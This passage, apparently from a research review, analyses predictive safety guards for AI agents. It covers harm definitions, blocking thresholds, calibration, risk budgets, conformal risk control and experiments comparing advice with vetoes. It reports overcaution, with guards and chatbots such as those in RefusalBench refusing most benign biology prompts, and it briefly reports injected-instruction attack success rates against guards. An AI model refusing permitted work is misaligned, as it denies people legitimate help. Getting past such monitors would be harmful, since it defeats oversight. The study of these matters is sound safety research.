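If harm is defined as a yes-or-no event, losing a holiday photo and losing a payroll count equally. Designers can set a separate threshold for each, or weight the probability of each loss by its severity. With weighting, if losing the payroll is fifty times worse, a 1% chance of losing it counts five times as much as a 10% chance of losing the photo.

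WebGuard's grades also reflect whether the user can undo an action, but that can change with time. Suppose the shared drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the auditor asks for the accounts on day 35. The agent's deletion was reversible at first, but nobody had a reason to reverse it in time. A better harm event would be "nobody can restore the file when someone next needs it". The predictor would then have to estimate when someone will notice the loss, as well as whether the deletion can be undone.

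### Harm that builds up in small steps

The choice of baseline also determines whether a guard detects gradual damage. Suppose an agent deletes 2% of the remaining entries from an audit log at every weekly clean-up, and harm means losing more than 5% of the log. A guard that compares each clean-up with the log just before it will never block one, and after 35 weeks half the log will be gone, but a guard that compares with the original log will block the third clean-up.

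A fixed starting point also has a drawback, because after two clean-ups it rules out almost any further trimming, even if a different agent asks to do it for a good reason.

Harm can also be spread over many people, as in the mental health chatbot example from Bengio and colleagues. No single conversation would show it, so the guard needs a definition of harm that covers all the conversations together.

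### Information that can help or hurt

A question about how much paracetamol is dangerous may come from a worried parent, a nurse or someone who intends self-harm. The guard usually can't distinguish between them, so its forecast has to cover everyone likely to ask. Suppose that among a thousand people who ask, a clear answer prevents 20 accidental overdoses and contributes to one deliberate overdose of equal severity. With an extra penalty λ on harm the answer contributes to, the value of answering is 20 − (1 + λ), so answering is better whenever λ is below 19. An operator who sets λ higher would accept 20 accidental overdoses to avoid contributing to one deliberate one.

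If a chatbot gives a figure that is also in the leaflet inside a medicine packet, its answer adds little risk compared with not answering. This argument is less convincing when the other source is another chatbot. Two companies could each release dangerous information because the other would have done so, and by this measure neither would have caused any harm. For rare and dangerous knowledge, designers should probably compare what happens if all such systems answer with what happens if none do.

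Harm can be easier to define closer to the dangerous act. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how harmful the molecules produced by automated medical research can be, and building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Neither measure depends on knowing why somebody asked a question.

### When the people involved disagree

Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, the fence or a worse crash, so the manufacturer says the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If that option counts, the car harmed him strictly. The dispute is about which options the manufacturer should have allowed, and the definition of harm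 doesn't settle that.

In a medical example, a system is better than doctors at finding tumours overall but misses one that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The hospital compares the death with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, while the family compares it with what a doctor would have done for this patient.

Consent can partly settle what a guard should count as harm. A company can accept a higher risk to its own files in return for fewer interruptions. But neither the company nor the developer can accept that risk for a former employee whose only proof of earnings is in the same folder. It therefore makes sense to let customers adjust the definition for harm to themselves and keep a stricter one for harm to others. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set acceptable risks through collective deliberation. Developers now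 make most of these decisions. Anthropic, for example, has a list of actions that the checker should never approve.

### How far people agree on what is harmful

If trained people can't apply a definition consistently, a model that learns from their labels probably can't either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

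A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because harmful actions are usually rare. Two raters who each labeled a random 5% of actions harmful would still agree on 90.5% of all actions.

Agreement seems to be highest when raters get a precise criterion. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators used a safety criterion written for each case and disagreed on only 6 of 216 agent runs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a chatbot's response broke a stated rubric and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Two experts who labelled the actions of phone agents for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had a kappa between about 0.69 and 0.85. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated how harmful prompts were, and their kappa was only 0.55. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a vaguer definition,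 because the researchers had chosen prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. The *LPS-Bench* annotators were also members of the project with experience in agent safety.

The size of the disagreements matters too. In *Paved with True Intents*, raters who disagreed were mostly one step apart on a four-point scale. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people gave the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the figure for risk only to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements about risk were at least two points on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the raters had different ideas of what was dangerous.

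Model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* reported a kappa of 0.71 between judges and people, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) reported 0.74 for final answers on a sample of 80 examples. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with 93.8% of human labels on whether a response was unsafe.

These raters judged texts and recordings, not what happened afterwards, so they could all agree that clearing out old logs is harmless and all be wrong. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition covers the harm that matters.

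### Evidence that would settle the question

Published scores can't show which definition works best, because the guards differ in too many other ways. A fair test would run one predictor with each of the three definitions, setting the thresholds so that every version stops the same share of harmless actions. Researchers would then compare how much damage each version lets through.

In a simulated office, researchers could copy the office's state before each proposed action, release the action in one copy and hold it in the other, and keep all other events the same. They would then see both outcomes. Judges who did not know which guard was in use could rate the damage in each copy. The tasks should include harmless rule breaches, damage that is already under way, gradual losses and cases where doing nothing is dangerous, because these are where definitions of harm give different results.

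If written rules prevented as much damage as the causal definition, there would be little reason to make the extra forecast. The rules seem likely to do as well for deleting files, but less likely to for advice, where silence can be harmful. Advice is also harder to test, because nobody can give the same woman two different replies and see what she does after each. A trial that randomly assigned people to one of two acceptable replies would show which was safer on average, but not exactly how many people each reply harmed, as with the two treatments.

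## Where to set the threshold, and what false alarms cost

The operator has to choose how much risk to accept before the system can use a forecast of harm to allow or block an action. For deleting "backup_old", the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose the accounts than to keep an unwanted folder.

### The cost rule

Let L be the loss from releasing a harmful action and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Releasing an action with probability of harm p has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because a block is a mistake only if the action was harmless. The gate should therefore block when:

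p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + L)

If L is 999 times B, the threshold is 0.001. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Conversely, an operator who picks a threshold of 10% is treating a missed harm as only nine times as bad as a false alarm.

B depends heavily on what happens after a flag. Suppose rebuilding the lost accounts would take forty hours. If a false alarm takes the office worker one minute to confirm the deletion, L is 2,400 times B and the threshold is about 0.04%. If it ends the agent's task and wastes an hour, L is 40 times B and the threshold is about 2.4%. Anthropic says a false positive in Claude Code leads to a single retry instead of ending the session, so the threshold can be low. A guard that ends the task at the first flag, as SeerGuard does, needs a higher one.

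The rule is based on the assumption that blocking a harmful action has no downside, so it does not fit cases like the woman with the headache, where silence is also risky.

### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the predictor is calibrated, so that about one in a thousand actions rated at 0.1% causes harm. If its estimates were only a tenth of the true risk, a gate set at 0.1% would release actions with a true risk of up to 1%, ten times the level at which blocking becomes worthwhile.

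Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average the gaps. A perfect score is 0, and 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

Guard models have done poorly on this measure. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), even the best guards had average errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues measured an error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards they tested, and 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard.

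LLaDA-Guard classifies a text indirectly. It hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It then chooses the label that made the words easier to restore. Lek and colleagues argue that this stops a single alarming phrase, such as "credit card details", from determining the label by itself.

A guard can rank texts well and still give them probabilities that are too high or too low. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model was better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones (89.8 versus 84.5 out of 100). But at a 50% threshold, its F1 score was only 68.9, compared with 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard. Such tests often use a 50% threshold, even though it treats false alarms and missed harms as equally bad.

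Training a guard to forecast harm seems to improve its calibration. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one called *ProbGuard*, which is unrelated to the Markov-chain guardrail of the same name. Their guard reads the first few tokens of a chatbot's answer and estimates how likely the finished answer is to be unsafe. For training, the researchers had chatbots finish each opening 16 times and used the share of unsafe answers as the target. Averaged over nine combinations of chatbot and test set, the guard's calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the best rival, 0.20 for asking the chatbot itself to state a probability, and 0.32 for Llama Guard 3.

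This comparison favours the new guard, because it was trained and tested on the same kind of target. The model that judged the endings also wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless responses in a separate check. The test therefore can't show whether an estimate of 0.1% is right, and an average error of four percentage points is about forty times a threshold that low. An operator checking such a low estimate directly would have to release about 3,000 actions and see no harm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

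An operator who states the threshold in words, such as "release the action only if harm is unlikely", may allow riskier actions than intended. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models attach higher probabilities to phrases like "unlikely" than people do.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose agents propose a million actions, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A guard catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. It correctly blocks 95 actions and wrongly blocks 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. The table shows how much this share changes with the rate of harmful actions.

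| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct blocks per million actions | Wrong blocks per million actions | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Many benchmarks resemble the first row and ordinary office work is probably closer to the last, so a guard can score very well in a paper and still raise mostly false alarms in use. A guard's stated probabilities can be wrong for the same reason. LLaDA-Guard converts its score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a text rated 99% likely to be unsafe has odds of 99 to 1. If only one text in 10,000 is unsafe, the same score gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

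A guard that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having. If L is 999 times B, the 95 correct blocks prevent losses of about 94,900 times B, while the false alarms cause losses of 9,999 times B. If L is only 99 times B, the guard causes slightly more loss than it prevents. This calculation assumes that later false alarms do no more harm than the first, which is unlikely if people have to read them.

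### How errors add up over a task

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so small error rates accumulate. If a guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the first alarm ends the task, the agent fails more than a third of these tasks. To reduce that failure rate to 1%, the guard would have to wrongly stop only about one in 5,000 harmless steps.

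Small risks accumulate across actions. If 200 actions each have an independent 0.1% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A threshold that blocks only actions with a risk above 0.1% would allow all 200.

Real errors tend to cluster. A guard that misreads how one office names its folders will raise many false alarms there and few elsewhere, so they affect fewer tasks overall. The risks can also share a source. If all 200 depend on whether the finance team keeps its only records in old folders, the total risk could be as low as 0.1%, and it can't exceed 20%, the sum of the separate risks.

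False positives compound over a session, so the share of sessions with a block is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block by the classifier, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at the 0.4% false-positive rate from Anthropic's own tests, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of including a block. The 10% figure could therefore come from a useful classifier or from one that raises only false alarms.

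### Risk budgets

Instead of setting a threshold for each action, an operator can limit the total risk of a task. If the budget is 1% and the task has 200 actions, an equal split allows 0.005% per action. That split would block an action with a 0.5% risk even if the rest were almost perfectly safe, whereas a shared budget would allow it and leave 0.5 percentage points for the remaining actions. A shared budget can also be stricter than a fixed threshold. Two hundred actions at 0.09% each would all pass a threshold of 0.1%, but a shared budget of 1% would allow only the first eleven.

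*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a guard with a shared budget. TAS scores each step using an LLM's judgement and fixed rules about the tool and its inputs, then subtracts the score from the budget. Before the next action, it samples several possible outcomes and compares the worst of them with the remaining budget.

Averaging only the worst outcomes keeps many harmless ones from hiding a rare disaster. Suppose 3 units of the harm budget remain, and the guard samples ten outcomes, nine of which cause no harm and one of which causes 8 units. The average harm across all ten is 0.8, which fits the budget, but the average of the worst two is 4, which exceeds it.

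With an agent built on Llama 3 70B, 14% of planted-instruction attacks succeeded against TAS, compared with 45.5% without a defence and 34.5% with the best of three prompt-based defences. With Qwen2 72B, TAS beat the best alternative by only half a percentage point. These results are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the shared budget contributed. The costs are scores rather than probabilities, so the budget doesn't correspond to any particular chance of harm.

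A budget makes sense when the operator has promised to keep the total risk below some limit, or when several losses together would be much worse than the sum of each alone. For example, an office can probably rebuild one month of lost accounts from bank statements, but perhaps not five years of them. If each harmful action causes the same loss L regardless of what else goes wrong, applying the cost rule to each action already minimises the total expected cost, and a budget would only block later actions that were worth taking.

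The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that uses up its budget early may have to stop halfway through a transaction, like the agent that cancelled a ticket before buying the new one. Splitting one job into several sessions could also give an agent a fresh budget for each session. Bengio and colleagues leave budget resets to future work.

### Choosing a point on the curve

An operator with labelled examples can try many thresholds and plot the share of harmful actions the guard catches against the share of harmless ones it stops. Lowering the threshold moves the guard up the curve, towards more detections and more false alarms. If π is the share of all actions that are harmful, a lower threshold is worthwhile as long as:

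(increase in detection rate) / (increase in false-positive rate) > (B / L) × (1 − π) / π

If L is 999 times B and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is about 10, so each extra percentage point of false alarms must come with at least ten extra percentage points of detection.

Claude Code checks actions in two stages. Using only the first stage would catch 10.4 percentage points more of the harmful actions than using both, but it would also wrongly block 8.1 points more of the harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, using only the first stage would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 is harmful, about 77 times would be enough. The detection rates come from only 52 real cases, so these multiples are rough.

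The more compute-intensive second stage reads the same input as the first, with only the final instruction changed, and can reuse most of the first stage's computation. In Anthropic's tests, it had to examine fewer than one action in ten. The main weakness of any such pair is that the second stage never sees the harmful actions that the first lets through.

### Separate thresholds for serious harms

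The cost rule gives a lower threshold for more serious harms because L is larger. A single limit on the average error rate can hide failures on these serious harms. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tool calls, where an agent fills in fields such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient or the account that receives a payment.

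These target fields made up about 12% of all fields. A guard guaranteed only to keep errors to at most 1% of all fields could still get about 8% of target fields wrong, if all its errors fell on them. In one test, the overall error rate was just 2.9%, although the guard let through every attack on a target field.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a threshold and a risk limit for each kind of field. With a 1% limit for target fields, at most 0.3% of them went wrong with any of the six models. Each of the four single-threshold versions exceeded the limit with at least one model. But separate thresholds reduced the agents' usefulness score to 9–15%, compared with up to 43% for the single-threshold versions. The guard also had access to the attacker's text, which a real guard would not, so the trade-off may be worse in practice.

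### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold from past cases and works even if the predictor's scores are not calibrated. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit false alarms over a whole answer or conversation.

The same procedure would work for agents. The operator collects n harmless tasks and records the predictor's scores at every step. For each candidate threshold, k is the number of these tasks in which at least one score passes it. The operator then chooses the strictest threshold that satisfies:

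(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

ε is the acceptable rate of false alarms per task. With 999 harmless tasks and ε at 5%, the threshold may trigger alarms in at most 49 of them. A new harmless task has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average over the sets of tasks that the operator might have collected. A more cautious version adds a margin so that the limit holds for all but a small, preset share of those sets. The method counts an alarm at any step as an alarm for the whole task, so it accounts for false alarms compounding across steps without assuming that errors are independent. Lin and colleagues set one of DreamGuard's thresholds in a similar way.

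The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a guard that never raises an alarm satisfies it. In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the limit, but detection depended on the quality of the scores. A classifier trained on similar data caught nearly all harmful answers, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another dataset. An operator can limit misses instead of false alarms, but with a poor predictor this requires stopping many harmless tasks.

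Limiting misses also requires examples of harm. By the same formula, a limit of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. Rahman and colleagues had between 0 and 22 examples of fields containing credentials, such as passwords, in each round of their experiment. The lowest limit they could guarantee for these fields ranged from about 7% to 64% on average, depending on the model, so they pooled credential fields with other high-risk fields. The method therefore works least well for rare and serious harms, even though operators would most want a guarantee against those.

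The guarantee also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order does not matter. A new version of the agent or an attacker who studies the guard could break this assumption. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested thresholds on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. When a threshold set on one dataset was used on another, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold did no better in these cases, although it helped when conditions changed gradually.

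Kotte also emphasises a minimum blocking rate that applies whatever the threshold. If a share μ of proposals is harmful and at most a share α of released actions may be harmful, the gate has to block at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all proposals. With 5% harmful proposals and a target of 1%, that is about 4%, and a real guard would have to block more because some of its blocks would be wrong. When only one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the 1% target is met without any guard, so a limit on misses is a more useful target for ordinary agents.

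A guarantee for one check does not automatically extend to several in a row. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises this problem for systems that pass inputs from one model to the next. The simplest safe assumption is that the error limits add up, so five checks with limits of 1% each have a combined limit of 5%.

### How often guards stop harmless requests

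Recent tests show large differences between guards. Lek and colleagues used PHTest, a set of prompts that contain alarming words but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The second column gives an average F1 score on six benchmarks of harmful and harmless text.

| Guard | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 78 |
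| LLaDA-Guard | 12% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20% | 83 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 70 |

ShieldGemma rarely flags a harmless prompt, but it is a poor guard, with a low F1 score at the same threshold. WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same F1 score, yet WildGuard wrongly flags about twice as many harmless prompts. Some false alarms can therefore be avoided without more misses. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so false alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic.

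General models can also be overcautious as judges. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 labelled 41% of the harmless responses in one dataset as unsafe, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled 39%. Both caught more than 99% of the unsafe responses. These results depend on the dataset's labels, and some of the responses it labels harmless may be debatable.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested chatbots with prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of all the prompts, including the more sensitive ones, so their low rates are not clearly better. One alternative framing of the prompts raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. These figures are for whole chatbots rather than separate guards, but a refusal from either denies a biologist the answer.

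### Users who switch the guard off

People who find a safeguard annoying often remove it. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, users had to approve commands themselves. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. Nearly half of active users had written rules that automatically approve some commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

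A stricter guard can prevent less harm than a lenient one if users switch it off more often. Suppose a strict guard catches 95% of harmful actions while it is on, but users switch it off in 25% of sessions, while a lenient one catches 85% and users switch it off in 5%. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the strict guard catches about 71% of all harmful actions and the lenient one about 81%.

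### Reviewers who approve by habit

Sending uncertain cases to a person could reduce wrong blocks without adding misses, provided the person reads them. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many did so without reading them. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because if only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.99%. Better evidence comes from the plans that Claude presented to the same users. They rejected 39% of these, so they evidently do read some requests.

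In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. They blocked six that the automatic checker had allowed, so adding their review to the checker would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Inattention also changes when asking is worthwhile. Let A be the cost of asking and r the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Asking is better than simply releasing the action when:

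r × p × L > A, which is the same as p > A / (r × L)

This level of risk is about seven times as high for a reviewer who catches 13.6% as for a perfect one. If the gate asks about more low-risk actions, r will probably fall further, so even fewer of those questions will be worth asking.

Hospitals have had this problem for years with software that warns doctors about their prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. At one medical centre, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted these more readily.

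Overriding an alert can be the right decision, and a careful doctor at that centre would also have dismissed most of the alerts. For this reason, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) set out to review whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were. The danger is that overriding becomes automatic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors then also miss the alerts that could prevent harm, and *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* links low acceptance to repeated inappropriate alerts. The comparison applies to people who review an agent's actions. It is of little use for understanding false alarms that go straight back to the agent, which can try another route without anyone reading them.

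### Strict or lenient

A strict threshold makes most sense when harm is severe and irreversible and a false alarm only forces a retry. The loss from the harm, L, can then be thousands of times the burden of a false alarm, B, and a guard is worth having even if 99% of its blocks are wrong. A strict threshold is also better against a hostile agent, because the agent will often propose harmful actions, which makes more of the blocks correct, and will keep looking for a proposal that passes.

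Supporters of a lenient threshold can reply that the harm from false alarms grows faster than their number. A few annoy users, but many lead users to switch the guard off or approve everything. Refusals can also do direct harm, as when someone needs medical advice. For ordinary office work, where most damage is repairable, a lenient guard that people leave on may well prevent more harm than a strict one they switch off.

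The disagreement is largely about the size of B and how often harm occurs, both of which can be measured. A company could randomly assign users to a strict or lenient threshold for several months, then compare the two groups' total damage (including damage in sessions where users had switched the guard off) and the working time they lost to false alarms.

The trial would need several million actions in each group for a reliable comparison. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that catches 95% of harmful actions lets through about 5 per million actions, and one that catches 85% lets through about 15. Even a trial of several months could be too short to detect a loss like the missing accounts, which nobody notices until an auditor asks. Smaller studies could supply some of the numbers sooner. Experts could label a random sample of released actions to estimate how common harm is, and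 researchers could run blocked commands in an isolated copy, as Wu and colleagues did, to count how many were harmless.

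## Does prediction make AI agents safer in practice?

The published results for SafePred, JANUS and DreamGuard compare whole systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues kept the agents and tasks the same and varied only the forecasts' influence, from no prediction to advice to a binding veto. In the advice setting, the agent decided when to consult the predictor.

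GPT-5.6-Terra, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3.7-Flash took turns as the main actor, and each served as its own predictor. The predictor received the proposed action, the history and the safety rules, and wrote a direct forecast in the style of SafePred.

### Two sets of tasks

The digital tasks came from a benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and office work. The user's request is always harmless, but the agent has to avoid tools and files it has no permission to use. On average, a task's list of tool permissions has about 55 entries, of which about 28 forbid a tool and only eight or nine mark one as useful.

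Zhao and colleagues report three scores for these tasks, each from 0 to 100:

- Safety adherence falls with every breach of the rules on tools, files and the sharing of information, and falls further for serious breaches.
- Action validity measures whether the agent chose suitable tools and targets without needless steps.
- Task completion gives credit for each part of the task that the agent finished.

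The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 scenarios in a physics simulator, with 388 safety risks. Each risk has a safety condition and a time for checking it. For example, if an agent has to put an apple on a stained plate, the simulator checks that the plate is clean before the apple touches it. A check made only at the end would miss the mistake if the agent wiped the plate afterwards.

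For these tasks, task success is the share of runs that reach the goal. Confirmed safe success is the share that reach the goal and pass every applicable safety check. A run with an unclear result on any of those checks does not count as a confirmed safe success.

### What advice and vetoes changed

On the digital tasks, the veto raised safety adherence for all four actors, and advice had mixed effects.

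| Actor | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, advice | Adherence, veto | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

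Qwen's adherence rose by more than eight points and its completion fell by about one, which most operators would accept. GLM's adherence rose by ten points, but its completion fell by more than eight. Action validity rose by about three points for Qwen and hardly changed for the other models.

Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without prediction three times, as a baseline for different predictors, and its adherence was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is therefore not much larger than the difference between runs of the same agent. The other three gains are clearly larger.

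The household results are much less favourable to the veto.

| Actor | Safe success, no prediction | Safe success, advice | Safe success, veto | Task success, no prediction | Task success, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

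Gemini was the only model whose rate of confirmed safe success rose with the veto, and that gain is doubtful. The percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 runs without prediction and 31 in 94 runs with the veto. Those counts would be about 20% and 19% of all 161 scenarios. If the veto halted the agent in the missing runs, leaving them out would make the veto look better than it was.

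The falls in safe success are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell by 5.5 percentage points when advice was available, although the model never consulted the predictor on a household task. Since a difference of that size can arise without any forecasts, GLM's seven-point fall with the veto may also be partly due to chance.

The weak household results may be partly due to the type of risk. About three-quarters of the risks in IS-Bench require the agent to do something after a risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking. A gate can stop an agent from lighting the stove, but it can't make the agent turn it off afterward.

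A simpler measure, which required no separate predictor, had a similar trade-off. When Lu and colleagues told agents to list the hazards before planning, safety improved by an average of 9.3%, but task success fell by 9.4%.

### The extra computation

The veto raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital task (6.3 times as much) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2 times). Advice roughly doubled token use on digital tasks and hardly changed it on household tasks, where the agents seldom asked for advice.

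The veto uses so many tokens because the predictor rereads the history and the rules for every check, and every rejection leads to another proposal and another check. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, SafePred less than doubled the agent's token use. The extra computation therefore depends heavily on how long the tasks are and how often the predictor rejects a proposal.

### How reliable the forecasts were

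Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recordings of finished tasks. Each model received the history up to some point and the next proposed action, then judged whether a particular step would break a safety rule. That step was either the proposed action itself (a horizon of one) or a later step, up to a horizon of six for digital tasks and three for household tasks.

Many models were right about most steps but missed a large share of the risky ones. Suppose 10 of 100 steps are risky. A predictor that flags two of the ten and nothing else is 92% accurate but misses 80% of the risky steps. Operators choosing a predictor should therefore look at its recall, the share of risky steps it catches, before its accuracy.

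Several models had much lower recall beyond the first step, even where their accuracy held steady. They also became worse at naming a rule that the step would break. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps on household tasks. Forecasting each step in turn did not consistently work better than forecasting the later step directly. For Qwen at six steps, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall but caught fewer of the risks.

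The rules given to the predictor also mattered. Zhao and colleagues tested each model with the full rules for the task and with only the rules they extracted from a training set. For household tasks, they also tried general safety advice alone. Full rules could improve recall, so some of the misses may have occurred because the predictor lacked information about what counts as harm.

This test is stricter than it needs to be for a guardrail. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version with personal details, and then confirms that the job is done. Only the publishing step counts as risky. A predictor that expected the disclosure one step late would make two errors, a miss at the publishing step and a false alarm at the next, but its warning would still have been useful.

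The test also concerns the agent's later actions, not later effects of its present action. A gate that checks every action can still stop the publication when the agent proposes it. With the folder "backup_old", there is no later action by the agent to block, because the harm comes when the auditor asks for the accounts. The poor results at longer horizons are therefore only indirect evidence about cases like the folder.

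### What happened when the forecasts were altered

To test whether the forecasts' content mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictor's feedback before it reached the gate and the agent. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, so that warnings became approvals and vice versa.

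The table gives the results for Qwen on the digital tasks. The last column is adherence multiplied by completion, because an agent can get a high adherence score by doing almost nothing. Liu and colleagues use a more detailed version of this product as their benchmark's overall score.

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion | Product, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64 |
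| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 64 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12 |

The agent broke even fewer rules with irrelevant explanations than with normal ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a guardrail can improve safety even if the agent does not use the forecast properly. But the predictor's verdict was unchanged, so the gate could still stop actions predicted to be risky. The safety gain therefore did not require the explanation, though it may have depended on the verdict.

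The explanation did help the agent finish its work. Without it, the agent was told that the gate had rejected an action but not what to change, and completion fell by more than ten points. That drop cancelled the veto's whole benefit on the combined measure.

The results with reversed forecasts show that comparing guards on adherence alone can favor one that stops most of an agent's work. A gate that follows reversed forecasts releases the actions that the predictor rates as risky and stops the ones it rates as safe. If the predictor rates most actions as safe, the agent can do little and so breaks few rules. With Gemini, reversed forecasts produced a perfect adherence score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

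These results suggest that part of a veto's benefit comes from interrupting the agent, whatever the reason. They don't show how large that part is. To measure it, the researchers would have needed a gate that blocked the same number of actions at random.

Like Qwen, GLM had higher adherence and lower completion when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or damaged. The same changes lowered both scores for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini made more use of what the forecasts contained.

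### Replacing the forecast with a trial run

To eliminate bad forecasts, Zhao and colleagues then ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate and the agent the observed result instead of a prediction.

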